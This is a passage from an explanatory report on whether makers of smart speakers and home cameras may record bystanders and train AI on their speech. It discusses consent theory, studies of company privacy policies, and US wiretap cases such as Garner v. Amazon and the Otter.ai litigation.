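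But authority over a home doesn't include authority over information about the people in it. A rule about smoking applies to what guests do during the visit, whereas training lets a company use their words afterwards. John Stuart Mill, whom Solove quotes, thought people should be free to act in matters that mainly affect themselves, and in matters that affect others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". The argument also assumes that a home has one decision-maker, but the partner lives there too and has as much right to set the rules as the person who registered the speaker.

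Owners also make unreliable representatives. In *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017), Pu and Grossklags found that people placed a significantly higher monetary value on their own personal data than on their friends'. In an earlier mathematical model, even rational users who cared about their friends sometimes adopted apps that invaded those friends' privacy. Both findings concern social network apps, but an owner setting up a speaker faces a similar temptation, because the owner gets the convenience and other people share the loss of privacy.

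Makers could help owners make better decisions about recording other people. *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell in which a person deciding for others has to realise that data is flowing, recognise that other people have a stake in it, and respect that stake. It also cites a study by Franz and Benlian, who found that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences. A setup screen with the question "Who else will this speaker hear?" might therefore make owners more considerate, but the maker still wouldn't have the consent of the other people recorded.

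Another argument is that staying after notice of recording counts as agreement. People agree to many things without saying so, and someone who walks past a sign about filming has little reason to complain about appearing in the background. In a home, staying counts as agreement only if the person understands the notice, can easily avoid the recording, and stays because they accept it.

Avoiding a smart speaker in someone's home is rarely easy. A friend would have to leave dinner, a cleaner give up a client, and a partner move out. The notice people get is also likely to be too narrow. A guest who hears "There's an Alexa in the kitchen" learns that a device may hear them, but not that a company may train on what it hears. Solove argues that inaction indicates nothing about consent. He would still accept notice with a chance to opt out for low-risk uses, because people stop taking requests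 seriously if companies ask about everything. But recording in a kitchen is hard to classify as low-risk, because nobody knows at the time of the notice whether the next remark will be about cooking or someone's antidepressants.

A third argument is that parents can agree for a child. A seven-year-old can't judge whether recordings of them should be used for training, so somebody else has to decide, and parents usually know the child best and care most about the outcome. Parents already decide on vaccinations and school photographs for these reasons. They may also have a good reason to agree, because a model trained on children's speech should understand their child better.

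Parents' consent is open to question because they hold their authority for the child's sake, while most of the benefit of training goes to the maker and its other customers. That doesn't rule out their consent, since parents may also enrol a child in low-risk medical research that won't help that child. But parents who want the smart speaker to work better have their own interest in agreeing, and a model may keep what it learned long after the child is old enough to object. Even where the law accepts a parent's signature for their own child, it can't cover a classmate who comes over to play.

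The last argument is that the harm to each person is too small to require consent. On this view, one request for a timer among billions of recordings barely affects a model, so using it harms the speaker very little, and asking would take more of a guest's attention than the matter deserves. This is probably right for many recordings.

However, a recording can have a tiny effect on a model and still seriously harm the person in it. The maker has to collect and store recordings before training on them, and people may see or hear them along the way. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, which the two sides settled in 2023. The commission found that Ring's employees and contractors could access customers' videos without consent, and that some employees had watched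 videos for their own purposes. The people in those videos included visitors and delivery workers who had never been Ring's customers.

Averages also hide rare harms. Ten million speakers at the rate in the Garner case would produce 288 million false wakes a year. If one in a million exposed something that led to the loss of a job or a relationship, 288 people a year would be harmed to train a model that would have been nearly as good without their recordings. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but a maker that argues from averages should have a real one.

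### What makers' policies and apps do

In practice, makers of home cameras rely mostly on the owner's agreement. From about 100 brands of doorbells and smart cameras, Liu and colleagues selected 20, partly for market share and for being active in both the United States and Europe, and analysed their privacy policies. All 20 described what they collected and what control customers had over it. Eleven clearly acknowledged that their devices might record bystanders, five did so partly, and four did not. Liu and colleagues call the brands that acknowledge bystanders a minority, although by their own ratings they are just over half. Of the two Amazon brands, Ring acknowledged bystanders and Blink did not.

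Brands that acknowledged bystanders rarely protected them. The researchers looked for practical ways for bystanders to learn about the recording, object to it, or seek redress. No brand fully met this standard, eight met it partly, and 12 did not meet it at all.

Ten of the brands used their policies to pass responsibility to owners. Google tells Nest customers, "You (not Nest) are responsible" for following the law, which may include getting visitors' explicit consent. Customers who give ADT information about another person declare that they have the authority to let ADT use it, and EZVIZ customers guarantee that they have the person's approval. If these clauses cover footage, a company can hold a written assurance that a visitor consented even though nobody asked the visitor. The arrangement also affects who gets sued. In 2021, a British woman won a lawsuit against her neighbour over Ring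 cameras that picked up images and sound from her property.

The sample had no smart speakers or robots, and the researchers did not rate what the policies allowed in training. A policy can also omit protections that a device gives bystanders, such as a recording light.

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 apps from Apple's App Store in mainland China and reviewed their privacy policies. Of these apps, 36 could operate cameras. Nineteen of the 49 had policies that explained how the account holder could share data with other users, usually members of the household. None of the apps covered visitors or neighbours, and none notified people without accounts, asked for their consent, or let them delete data about themselves. A few apps had permission settings for bystanders, but only the main account holder could change them.

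All 49 policies let the company share personal information with business partners for purposes such as research and development or advertising, but only 12 explained how users could manage this sharing. If account holders have so little control over how their data is used for development, people without accounts are unlikely to have more.

### Being heard, being stored and being used for training

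When the seven-year-old asks for a song, the child wants the speaker to hear the request. The maker needs that permission to play the song, and may also need to store the request briefly in case something goes wrong. It can do both without training on the recording.

Fairness is the best reason for thinking that the first permission implies the last. The speaker recognizes the child's speech partly because it learned from earlier customers, so people who benefit should contribute in turn. 1X's chief executive made a similar argument when he spoke of a "social contract" with buyers. But having a duty to contribute, if there is one, isn't the same as having agreed to contribute. The duty is also strongest for the partner, who uses the speaker every day, and doesn't apply at all to the cleaner, who never even gave the speaker permission to hear the phone call it picked up in the background.

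The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) also separates these uses in its guidelines on voice assistants. According to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, the EDPB accepts that a maker needs no prior consent to carry out a request, but treats consent as the only appropriate legal basis for having people review recordings and transcripts to improve the assistant through machine learning. Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* adds that, in the EDPB's view, only registered users can give this consent, so for anyone else, the assistant should only carry out commands. Under that rule, even a partner who was happy to contribute recordings would have to register first.

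Google's rule against training on unidentified guests' requests shows that a product can make the same separation. Deletion is harder. *New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection* (Terés and Agustinoy, 2021) reports that makers must let people who haven't registered see, correct and erase their data. To do this for the friend, a maker would need a way to find one unnamed voice in the owner's account without showing the friend other people's recordings.

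### The case against relying on consent

Some researchers think that individual consent is the wrong tool for problems like these. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) reviews work on situations in which some people's actions affect other people's privacy. In one example, Benjamin Mako Hill ran his own email server for 15 years, then realised that Google had most of his email anyway because the people he wrote to used Gmail.

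*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) explains how one person's disclosures can expose another through their social ties, similarities, or differences. Incidental capture depends on social ties. Natalie Ram's Jotwell review of the article describes one type, "bycatch", in which someone trying to learn about one person foreseeably collects information about another, as happens with police body cameras.

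The other two mechanisms can expose people who were never recorded or who refused to take part. If a model learns from other children how a seven-year-old sounds, it may be able to guess a child's age from a few words, even if that child's parents refused training use. If the owner and partner both enrol their voices, an unfamiliar voice on the cleaner's usual morning is probably hers. Barocas and Levy argue that people can barely manage decisions about their own privacy, and that adding other people's interests would only increase the burden, so they don't conclude that owners should try harder to consider everyone else.

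The number of requests is a further problem. If each of the cleaner's eight homes had a speaker and a camera, and each device asked her separately about storage and training, she would face 32 requests. Reading the policies behind them would take far longer than answering, since He and colleagues estimate that an adult would need 52 to 71 minutes to read a typical policy in their sample. Solove argues that stricter consent rules can make matters worse, because people who face too many requests click to dismiss them, and companies then have a record of agreement that encourages them to do more with the data.

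Solove would keep consent, because abolishing it would leave governments to decide every use of personal data and would override people who are happy to trade theirs. He proposes "murky consent", a weak permission that comes with four duties for the company. It must ask in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks. Training AI is one of his examples of an unexpected use. If people had no reason to expect it, merely adding it to a privacy notice would not give the company valid permission, whether they had opted in or failed to opt out.

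Solove designed these duties for people who deal with a company directly, and a bystander hasn't given even murky consent. But the duties can apply without consent, so the friend gets some protection without having to notice the speaker, read anything, or interrupt dinner.

Solove admits that these duties would achieve little without strict enforcement. He welcomes uncertainty about what counts as reasonable because it should keep companies cautious, but a product team still has to decide which recordings go into the next training run. Duties alone also give people no say, so a friend who objects to any training use, however safe, would still need a way to refuse.

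### What a model loses without bystanders

A maker that took these duties seriously might exclude all recordings of bystanders from training, but the model would then probably get worse at understanding some bystanders. People like Lorlie Tesoriero, the Garner plaintiff who wanted Alexa to handle her accent better, have reason to object to the use of their recordings and also to want a model trained on voices like theirs.

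A rule that allowed only registrants' speech would remove almost all children's speech, because children don't normally register smart speakers. It would do less damage to the recognition of accents, because people with every common accent buy the devices, although recognition could get worse for groups who mostly encounter them as workers or visitors. Shared homes would be a particular problem, because a strict rule would discard recordings with two voices, and models learn from these to follow one person while another is talking.

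This drawback is a reason to look for other sources of speech, but it doesn't justify taking recordings without permission. A seven-year-old who has to ask for a song three times has a legitimate complaint about the speaker. The maker can respond by asking some families to help, and it doesn't have to use recordings of every child its speakers have heard.

### Four options for a product team

A team could ask everyone for consent, and the request needn't involve a form. According to Ecovis' *European Data Protection Board adopts guidelines on consent under the GDPR*, the EDPB accepts a gesture such as waving at a smart camera, provided that people have clear information and know what they agree to by making it. By the same logic, a smart speaker could ask aloud and accept a spoken yes. This would suit the partner, who can think about it and change the answer later, but it would suit the others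 badly. The friend would have to answer in front of the host, the cleaner would have to answer in her employer's kitchen, and the child's yes would not be valid. To respect the friend's "no" at the next dinner, the speaker would also have to recognise the friend, which might mean keeping a voiceprint of someone who had declined to be recorded.

A guest mode would let the household pause training while visitors are there. In the focus groups for *I would have to evaluate their objections* (2021), one participant drew both a camera that blurred faces until people opted in and a red switch at the front door that turned off every connected device. A switch that visitors can see and use is better than a setting in the owner's app, because the owner will sometimes forget. But the cleaner may be afraid to touch it, and a guest mode doesn't protect the partner or the child, because they are never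 guests. The name can also be misleading. In two of the apps that He and colleagues tested, the guest mode only let people try the app without creating an account.

If bystanders were excluded by default, the maker would train on a recording only if everyone audible in it had agreed. This is the best of these options for the friend and the cleaner because they wouldn't have to do anything. But software has to decide who is audible, and it will sometimes mistake the child for a parent or miss a quiet voice over a running tap. If it discards every doubtful recording, the maker loses useful data, so the team will be under pressure to relax the threshold for keeping recordings. Someone outside the team should therefore set that threshold and check samples of the recordings the software accepts.

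Recruited and paid volunteers can come closest to meeting all the conditions of valid consent. The maker can explain the training, offer a real choice, and let people withdraw their recordings before training begins. It can also recruit the people whom exclusion leaves out: children, if they are willing and their parents agree, and speakers with certain accents.

The main limit is scale. At the Garner average of 2.4 false wakes per device per month, collecting 1,000 would take about 417 months of recording with one speaker, or a year in 35 homes with one speaker each. A thousand real examples could still be valuable for testing, and the team could create more by playing television programmes to speakers in an empty room. Pay is also a problem, because a large enough sum may persuade someone short of money to accept recording they would otherwise refuse.

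Humbert and colleagues point to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that paid Facebook users to take a survey and then gathered data about all their friends, who had never agreed. On a smaller scale, a smart speaker in a volunteer's kitchen could record friends and family without their agreement. The team would have to recruit whole households, record only at agreed times, and delete any session that an unexpected visitor walks into. They should also unplug the speaker before an expected visitor, such as a cleaner, arrives.

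## Checking United States recording law

In the United States, whether a maker could legally record someone usually depends on laws that legislators wrote before these devices existed, to stop people from tapping telephones and hiding microphones. These laws mainly regulate the act of recording a conversation, so a maker that wants to train on a guest's voice first has to check whether it was allowed to record it.

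Five questions decide most cases:

1. Was there a protected communication, such as a private conversation?
2. Was the maker a party to it?
3. Who consented to the recording?
4. Did the maker intercept the conversation intentionally?
5. Did the maker use the recording for its own ends?

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, a robot's silent video of the cleaner dusting a shelf falls outside these laws because it doesn't capture a conversation, although other laws may protect her.

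### One participant's consent under federal law

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits people from intentionally intercepting oral communications, and from using or disclosing communications they know were intercepted illegally. Training is a use, so a maker that knowingly trained on illegal recordings could break the act a second time.

The act makes a large exception for recordings made by a participant in the conversation, or by an outsider with one participant's prior consent. Lawyers call this one-party consent, and many states have the same rule. If the host has agreed to recording, federal law doesn't require the friend's consent for a smart speaker to record their dinner conversation.

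The consent has to come from somebody in the conversation, though. If the host leaves to answer the door and the friend keeps talking to the partner, the host's agreement doesn't cover what they say. It also doesn't cover the cleaner's phone call to her doctor, because only she and the doctor are parties to it.

One-party consent also fails if the interception is "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy. Under this crime-or-tort exception, people who secretly record their own conversations for blackmail can't use their own consent as a defense. Plaintiffs in recent AI cases argue that training a model can be the tort.

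### Everyone's consent under California law

California requires every participant's consent to a recording. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* in Taylor v. ConverseNow (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes the two most important sections of the state's penal code on recording.

Section 631 concerns messages that travel over a "wire, line, or cable". It prohibits tapping the line, learning the contents of a message in transit without everyone's consent, using information obtained in either way, and helping someone else do any of this. Section 632 fits a conversation in a kitchen much better, because it prohibits intentionally recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent, whether the people are on the telephone or in the same room. A conversation is confidential if a participant can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing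 or recording it, so a friend who has noticed the smart speaker on the worktop may have a weaker claim than one who hasn't.

Victims can sue for the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Eating Recovery Center's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Under the federal act, they can claim the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

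At the Garner rate of 2.4 false wakes a month, a California household would have about 29 a year. If each one captured a confidential conversation involving a partner who had never agreed to be recorded, the partner could in theory claim about $144,000 for the year. In practice, many false wakes record a television, and the partner would have to prove each violation, but a company with millions of speakers would still have a reason to settle.

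### Garner v. Amazon: commands and conversations

Garner v. Amazon, filed by Alexa users in 2021, concerns people who live with a device that someone else registered. Plaintiffs who had registered devices lost their wiretap claims early because they had accepted Amazon's terms. Kaeli Garner sued as a non-registrant but also lost her wiretap claim because she turned out to have registered a device.

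By March 2026, four non-registrants still had wiretap claims: Lorlie Tesoriero in Washington, Ricky Babani in Florida, Michael McNealy in New Hampshire and Caron Watkins in Maryland. Amazon asked Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. When Lasnik let a claim continue, that did not mean the plaintiff had won it.

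Lasnik had already ruled that deliberate requests to Alexa don't violate the federal act, because Amazon is a party to them. The plaintiffs effectively conceded that a command is not a private conversation under Washington law. Lasnik added that a person who intentionally speaks to a device that works only by recording has consented to the recording.

The plaintiffs argued that recording a command inside the speaker was different from streaming it to Amazon's servers. Lasnik rejected the distinction because the claims depended on consent to the recording itself, not on how Amazon later stored or processed it. By that reasoning, recording law gives almost no protection to a partner who talks to the speaker every day and objects only to training on the recordings. Most of what a speaker records is deliberate requests, so most of the training data falls outside these claims.

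False wakes are different because the people recorded were talking to each other. Amazon argued that Washington's statute didn't apply because Alexa isn't "designed to record" conversations meant for someone else. Lasnik answered that Alexa is a device designed to record speech, and that the statute still covers it when it records the wrong speech by accident.

Amazon had more success arguing that many false wakes are too short or garbled to be conversations. Washington courts have excluded recordings of mainly unintelligible sounds, even if they include a few words. Lasnik accepted that this could defeat some claims but said that someone would have to examine the recordings one by one.

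### Why one spouse's registration counted and another's didn't

Amazon argued that McNealy and Tesoriero had in effect registered through their spouses. Under the law of agency, a person can authorise an agent to make legal commitments for them. The agent must reasonably believe, from what that person has said or done, that the person wants the agent to do so.

The evidence against McNealy was strong. He and his wife bought their first Alexa device together. She had his permission to use his name and do anything she wanted on his behalf with electronic equipment. She also programmed particular functions he asked for. Lasnik ruled that she had registered the device for both of them, and he dismissed McNealy's claim.

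Tesoriero's husband, by contrast, appeared to have bought and set up the device himself. Amazon relied on her remark that she wasn't technically minded and left such things to him. But she said this while describing who unboxed and assembled the device, and it didn't necessarily mean he could accept contracts for her. Lasnik found that Amazon hadn't proved agency clearly enough to avoid a trial, though he didn't rule it out.

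If the couple in the example household chose the speaker together and the partner asked the owner to connect it to their shared calendar, a court might treat the owner as the partner's agent. If the owner brought the speaker home without the partner's involvement, the partner's position is closer to Tesoriero's. The maker can't tell from its registration records which case applies.

Amazon also wrote its terms to bind anyone who uses Alexa under the registrant's account. Lasnik held that this clause didn't bind Tesoriero, Babani or Watkins. People who knowingly take advantage of a contract can sometimes be held to its obligations, but these plaintiffs were suing under laws that would protect them even without the contract, and they weren't trying to enforce any of its terms. Using an appliance that someone else bought also doesn't show that a person knows about the buyer's contract.

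Lasnik contrasted this with a case in which a husband shopped through his wife's Amazon account, implying that he was the account holder. Using Alexa doesn't imply that, because anyone in the room can speak to it.

The result might be different in California. In Tice v. Amazon, a federal district court there held that under California law spouses are automatically each other's agents, at least for arbitration agreements. Lasnik found no sign of such a rule in Washington. A married partner in California could therefore have the stronger recording statute but find it harder to avoid being bound by the terms the owner accepted.

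The terms also matter because they apply Washington law to registrants wherever they live. For non-registrants, Lasnik applied the law of each person's home state, because they had no contract with Amazon and the recording happened where they lived. A company therefore can't assume that its choice of state law for customers will also bind the people around them.

### How suing Amazon became consent

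Amazon also argued that Tesoriero had agreed to the recordings by using Alexa for years. It relied on State v. Townsend (2002), in which Washington's Supreme Court found that a man had consented to the recording of his emails and online chats. Email can't work without a stored copy, and the chat software had warned him that the recipient might keep the messages.

Lasnik found the comparison unhelpful for false wakes. Tesoriero's conversations at home involved no technology until Alexa intercepted them. Unlike Townsend, she had never had to read or accept the company's disclosures, and the existence of an online policy didn't prove she knew about it. She had created a voice profile and told the device how to address her, but neither step showed she knew it could record her private conversations.

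Lasnik held that she had consented to any false wakes after she sued, because by then she knew that they could happen, yet she stayed in the home and kept using the device. Her Washington claim can therefore cover only recordings made before the lawsuit.

This reasoning can disadvantage people who can't control the device. Lasnik considered what Tesoriero knew and did, but not whether she could have persuaded her husband to get rid of it. The same approach could defeat a claim by the cleaner if she read a newspaper article about false wakes and went to work as usual the next day. Makers could also benefit from it by warning bystanders, because a clear warning may establish legal consent even when leaving is unrealistic. But other states need not follow Washington, and Lasnik noted no sign that Florida had adopted the Washington decisions Amazon relied on.

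### What the judge decided and what he left open

In the same case, Lasnik dismissed registrants' claim that Amazon had deceived customers in violation of Washington's consumer protection law. Amazon had disclosed that false wakes happen and that it uses recordings to improve its services, and nothing in its terms limited those services to Alexa. For some other practices, he assumed deception for the sake of argument, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the relevant statements, so the statements couldn't have caused their losses. Tesoriero, unlike these plaintiffs, benefited from not having read Amazon's documents.

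| Issue | What Lasnik decided | What Lasnik assumed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's disclosures | Amazon disclosed false wakes and its use of recordings to improve services | Assumed that statements about keeping and using false wakes were misleading for part of the period, and that Amazon broke promises to delete audio |
| Unpaid use of voice data | Misleading statements that nobody had read didn't cause the loss | Assumed that taking voice data without payment can be an injury under consumer law |
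| Registration by a spouse | McNealy's wife acted for him | Whether Tesoriero's husband acted for her |
| Implied consent | Tesoriero consented to false wakes after she sued | Whether she knew enough to consent earlier |
| Intent under federal law | No ruling either way | Whether Amazon intentionally intercepts conversations by selling devices that it knows will have false wakes |

Babani's Florida claim and Watkins' Maryland claim survived because Amazon had not analysed those states' statutes separately, so Lasnik had no basis for ruling in the company's favour. Lasnik did not find that false wakes are illegal in either state.

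Intent may decide the federal claims. An accidental recording seems unintentional, but such mistakes are foreseeable to a company that sells millions of recorders and knows that about one recording in 100 will be a mistake. Lasnik left the question of intent for a jury or judge to decide case by case, along with whether non-registrants should have expected, before they sued, to be recorded.

### Why non-registrants got no class

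In July 2025, Lasnik let the registrants sue as a class, with a few people representing everyone who had a similar claim. *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (MLex, 2025) reports that he did not let the non-registrants do the same, because they had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. He also found that questions about individuals, such as what each person knew, outweighed the questions the group had in common.

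Non-registrants have no account that lists their recordings. To count those recordings, Amazon might have to compare voices across other people's accounts, perhaps by making voiceprints of the people suing it for recording them. This makes non-registrants, who have the least say over the device, the hardest people to bring together in a lawsuit. Without a class action, someone recorded for only a few seconds would have to hire their own lawyer.

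Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the registrants' class, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025) reported. Lasnik's March 2026 order dismissed the claim the class was formed to pursue. In April the plaintiffs asked him to reinstate it, arguing that he had ignored evidence about Amazon's disclosures. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May 2026, the latest entry in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

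### The Google and Apple settlements

A similar lawsuit against Google, filed in July 2019, ended in a settlement without a ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs, who included Melissa Spurr and her minor child, alleged that Google Assistant recorded conversations after "false accepts", the case's term for false wakes, and that Google used some of the recordings to improve speech recognition. Google denied wrongdoing and agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million.

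The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California defines two groups. The first covers users who bought a Google-made device between May 2016 and March 2026. The second, the privacy class, covers users and members of their households whose communications Google recorded through a false accept or disclosed to an outside reviewer. It defines a household as "a group of individuals sharing a common abode".

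The partner and the seven-year-old would therefore qualify if Google Assistant had recorded them in this way, with a parent filing the child's claim. The cleaner and the friend would not, because they live elsewhere. Visitors get no payment but keep any right they had to sue. Household members who did nothing by the deadline, however, received no money and still gave up their claims, even if they had never had a Google account through which the company could notify them.

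The settlement also gives each privacy claimant one point, while a buyer gets four points per device for up to three devices. Someone who bought three speakers and never had a false accept could receive 12 times as much as a partner whose private conversations went to a reviewer.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman heard arguments about Google's Assistant privacy settlement on 1 October 2026. She overruled seven objections and gave final approval on 13 October. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 and privacy claimants about $2 to $10. Lawyers receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, and each of the four named plaintiffs receives $5,000. Payments had to wait for a formal judgment.

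The difference in points reflects how strong each group's case looked. In 2022 Freeman had allowed a class of purchasers but refused a class of users who had false-accept recordings. Purchasers could cite a contract and a price. People who had only been overheard had the same difficulty as Garner's non-registrants in proving what happened to each of them, so they had less bargaining power.

Apple agreed to a similar $95 million settlement over Siri in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Another maker cannot tell from either settlement whether a false wake is illegal. The Google notice lists only payments as benefits, so it gives no guidance on what should happen to a model already trained on the recordings.

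### When training makes a service provider an eavesdropper

Companies that record conversations for a customer often argue that they merely serve that customer, like the manufacturer of a tape recorder. Courts have tested this argument mostly in telephone cases, and two older California decisions set out the opposing positions. In Rogers v. Ulrich, a man recorded his own call, and the court found no violation of section 631 because nobody listens secretly to a conversation they are part of. In Ribas v. Clark, a woman asked someone to listen to her call with her ex-husband, and the court found that the listener could be liable as an "unannounced second auditor" despite her request.

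The question in Taylor v. ConverseNow was which of these an AI company resembles. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card number. An automated assistant run by ConverseNow took the order. She said she thought she was dealing only with Domino's, and that ConverseNow used customers' calls to improve its own product.

Courts have disagreed about how to treat such a company. Some ask whether it acts as an extension of its customer. In Graham v. Noom, for example, the court treated a company that recorded visits to a client's website as an extension of the client because nobody alleged that it had used the recordings for itself. Other courts ask whether the company is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. Judge Susan Illston chose this capability test in August 2025. She let Taylor's claims proceed because ConverseNow's own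 website described how its system learned from millions of conversations.

The capability test is strict for a maker that trains on customers' recordings. In an earlier case that Illston cited, a court let a claim proceed over Amazon Connect, Amazon's call-centre software, partly because Amazon's terms let it use the calls to develop AI. A plaintiff can establish that the company is an outsider without showing that it trained on a particular call. Proof of actual use matters only for the separate claim that the company used an illegally intercepted communication. A promise not to train on recordings may therefore be a weaker defence than a system that prevents the company from doing so.

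Illston still required intent, which means acting deliberately. Taylor could meet that test at this early stage because ConverseNow had tailored its software to answer Domino's calls. Illston also found that the address and card details Taylor was complaining about could make the call confidential, although ConverseNow argued that there was "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni".

### Meetings with someone else's notetaker

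A lawsuit over Otter, an AI service that joins and transcribes online meetings, is closer to a bystander's situation. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, had no Otter account, and another participant's software recorded him. The plaintiffs say Otter trained its models on the speech of people like him. In its policy, Otter told account holders to get permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Makers of home cameras similarly make owners responsible for getting permission.

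On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed in *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Otter had argued that it couldn't be a third-party eavesdropper because it acted for the meeting's host. Lee found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept conversations to develop its own models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

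The federal claim faced an extra obstacle because federal law normally requires only one participant's consent, and the account holder had consented. The plaintiffs invoked the crime-or-tort exception, as Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* describes. They argued that Otter intercepted the meetings to train on them without permission, and that this training was itself a wrong against the other participants. O'Connell reports that Lee found the theory plausible.

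The plaintiffs' argument may not survive a full hearing. If the recording itself could count as the tort, plaintiffs could describe almost any secret recording as an invasion of privacy, and the crime-tort exception would leave the one-party consent rule with almost no effect. Training happens after the recording and for a different purpose, which helps the plaintiffs, but they still have to show that the training is a tort.

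But Lee dismissed claims that Otter had broken computer-hacking laws, though *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (MLex, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs may amend their complaint. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs also failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. O'Connell writes that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a person who described a call with a medical provider, and that calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough. If judges treated homes in the same way, a claim about the friend's remark on antidepressants would be stronger than one about dinner conversation in general.

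Granola, another notetaker, faces a similar lawsuit filed in July 2026. It captures sound directly from the user's computer, so other people don't see it join the meeting. A smart speaker in a friend's kitchen doesn't appear on a list of participants either. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* quotes Granola's warning that it "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used" before a user opted out.

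### The case that went the other way

Using recordings to improve AI doesn't always defeat the company's defence. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a caller's claim against RingCentral, a telephone service, and Heartland Dental, a company that answered calls for a dentist's office. RingCentral's software transcribed the calls, summarised them and estimated callers' moods, and the caller said nobody had told her about this.

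The federal act exempts a provider of communication services that intercepts calls in the ordinary course of its business. Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies in class actions, reports that the court considered AI analysis central to the service RingCentral was selling, and considered refining the AI with data from the calls "at minimum incidental" to providing that service. A maker of household AI could make the same argument about its assistant, since customers buy it expecting it to understand them and training helps it do so.

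However, Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the caller relied only on the federal act and not on a state law such as California's. The exemption was also easier to apply because both sides agreed that RingCentral provided a communication service. A smart speaker maker would first have to establish that it provided one, then explain how recording a dinner conversation without being asked was an ordinary part of that service.

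Companies have also won under California law. *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California granted summary judgment to the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor in a privacy case in summer 2026. Illston and Lee only had to decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. A company that loses at that stage can still win once both sides produce evidence.

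### How far these cases reach into a home

ConverseNow and RingCentral are about telephone calls, and Otter and Granola are about online meetings. No court in these cases has decided what a company may record in a kitchen, so they are an imperfect guide to recording at home.

Section 631 protects messages travelling over a wire, line or cable, so it is a poor fit for the friend speaking to the host across a table. A plaintiff could argue that the smart speaker intercepts the words as it sends them to the maker, but by then the maker is sending its own recording. Section 632 avoids this problem because it covers people talking in each other's presence.

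Under section 632, bystanders at home may also have less need to prove that the maker trains on recordings, because Amazon is clearly not a participant in a dinner conversation, whereas it is unclear whether the company that answers a call to Domino's is a participant in that call. Proof of training would still help bystanders answer the argument that a smart speaker is only the owner's tape recorder, because a tape recorder's manufacturer doesn't keep a copy for its own research.

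Intent is harder to prove for a false wake than for a call or meeting. ConverseNow answers calls and Otter joins meetings on purpose, whereas smart speaker makers would rather not have false wakes. The crime-or-tort exception fits false wakes poorly for the same reason. It concerns the purpose of the interception, and a recording made by mistake wasn't made to train a model, even if the company later uses it for that.

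Garner didn't decide how the law treats incidental capture, which differs from a false wake because the device is recording when its maker intended. For example, the microphone may pick up the cleaner's call when the owner asks for a timer. The maker knows that an open microphone captures other people nearby, and it designed the device to send that sound to its servers. Those facts weaken any defense that it intended to record only the owner. A claim of accident is even weaker for a camera that records sound all day. Both situations may therefore carry more legal risk than false wakes, although the best-known lawsuits are about false wakes.

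### The partner, the cleaner and the guest

The table assumes that the owner accepted the maker's terms and that nobody else agreed to anything. It covers only consent, so a person whose consent was required but not given would still have to prove intent.

| Recording | One-party state | All-party state |
|---|---|---|
| The partner asks the speaker for a recipe | No violation, because the maker is a party | Probably no violation, because using the speaker implies consent to the recording |
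| A false wake captures the partner talking to the owner | The owner's agreement may be enough | The partner must consent too |
| The owner's request captures the cleaner's call to her doctor | The cleaner or the doctor must consent | Both must consent |
| The owner's request captures the friend's remark to the owner | The owner's agreement may be enough | The friend must consent too |

In a one-party state, the partner's claim over the false wake depends on what the owner agreed to. A maker could argue that the owner gave one participant's prior consent by accepting terms that disclosed false wakes. Lasnik's order doesn't settle this, because Amazon's federal arguments about false wakes concerned intent, expectations of privacy and later use. The maker's argument fails whenever the owner is out of the room. The partner has a stronger position in an all-party state, but could lose that advantage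 if the owner registered for them both, or if the partner knew about false wakes and kept living with the speaker.

The cleaner has the strongest claim of the three in a one-party state, because the owner isn't part of her call. A court might doubt that she could reasonably expect privacy while speaking within the owner's hearing. She could answer that letting an employer overhear half a conversation is different from letting a company record it. In California she would argue that the call was confidential, and its subject would support that argument. The doctor may also have a claim if the recording caught the doctor's voice, for instance over speakerphone.

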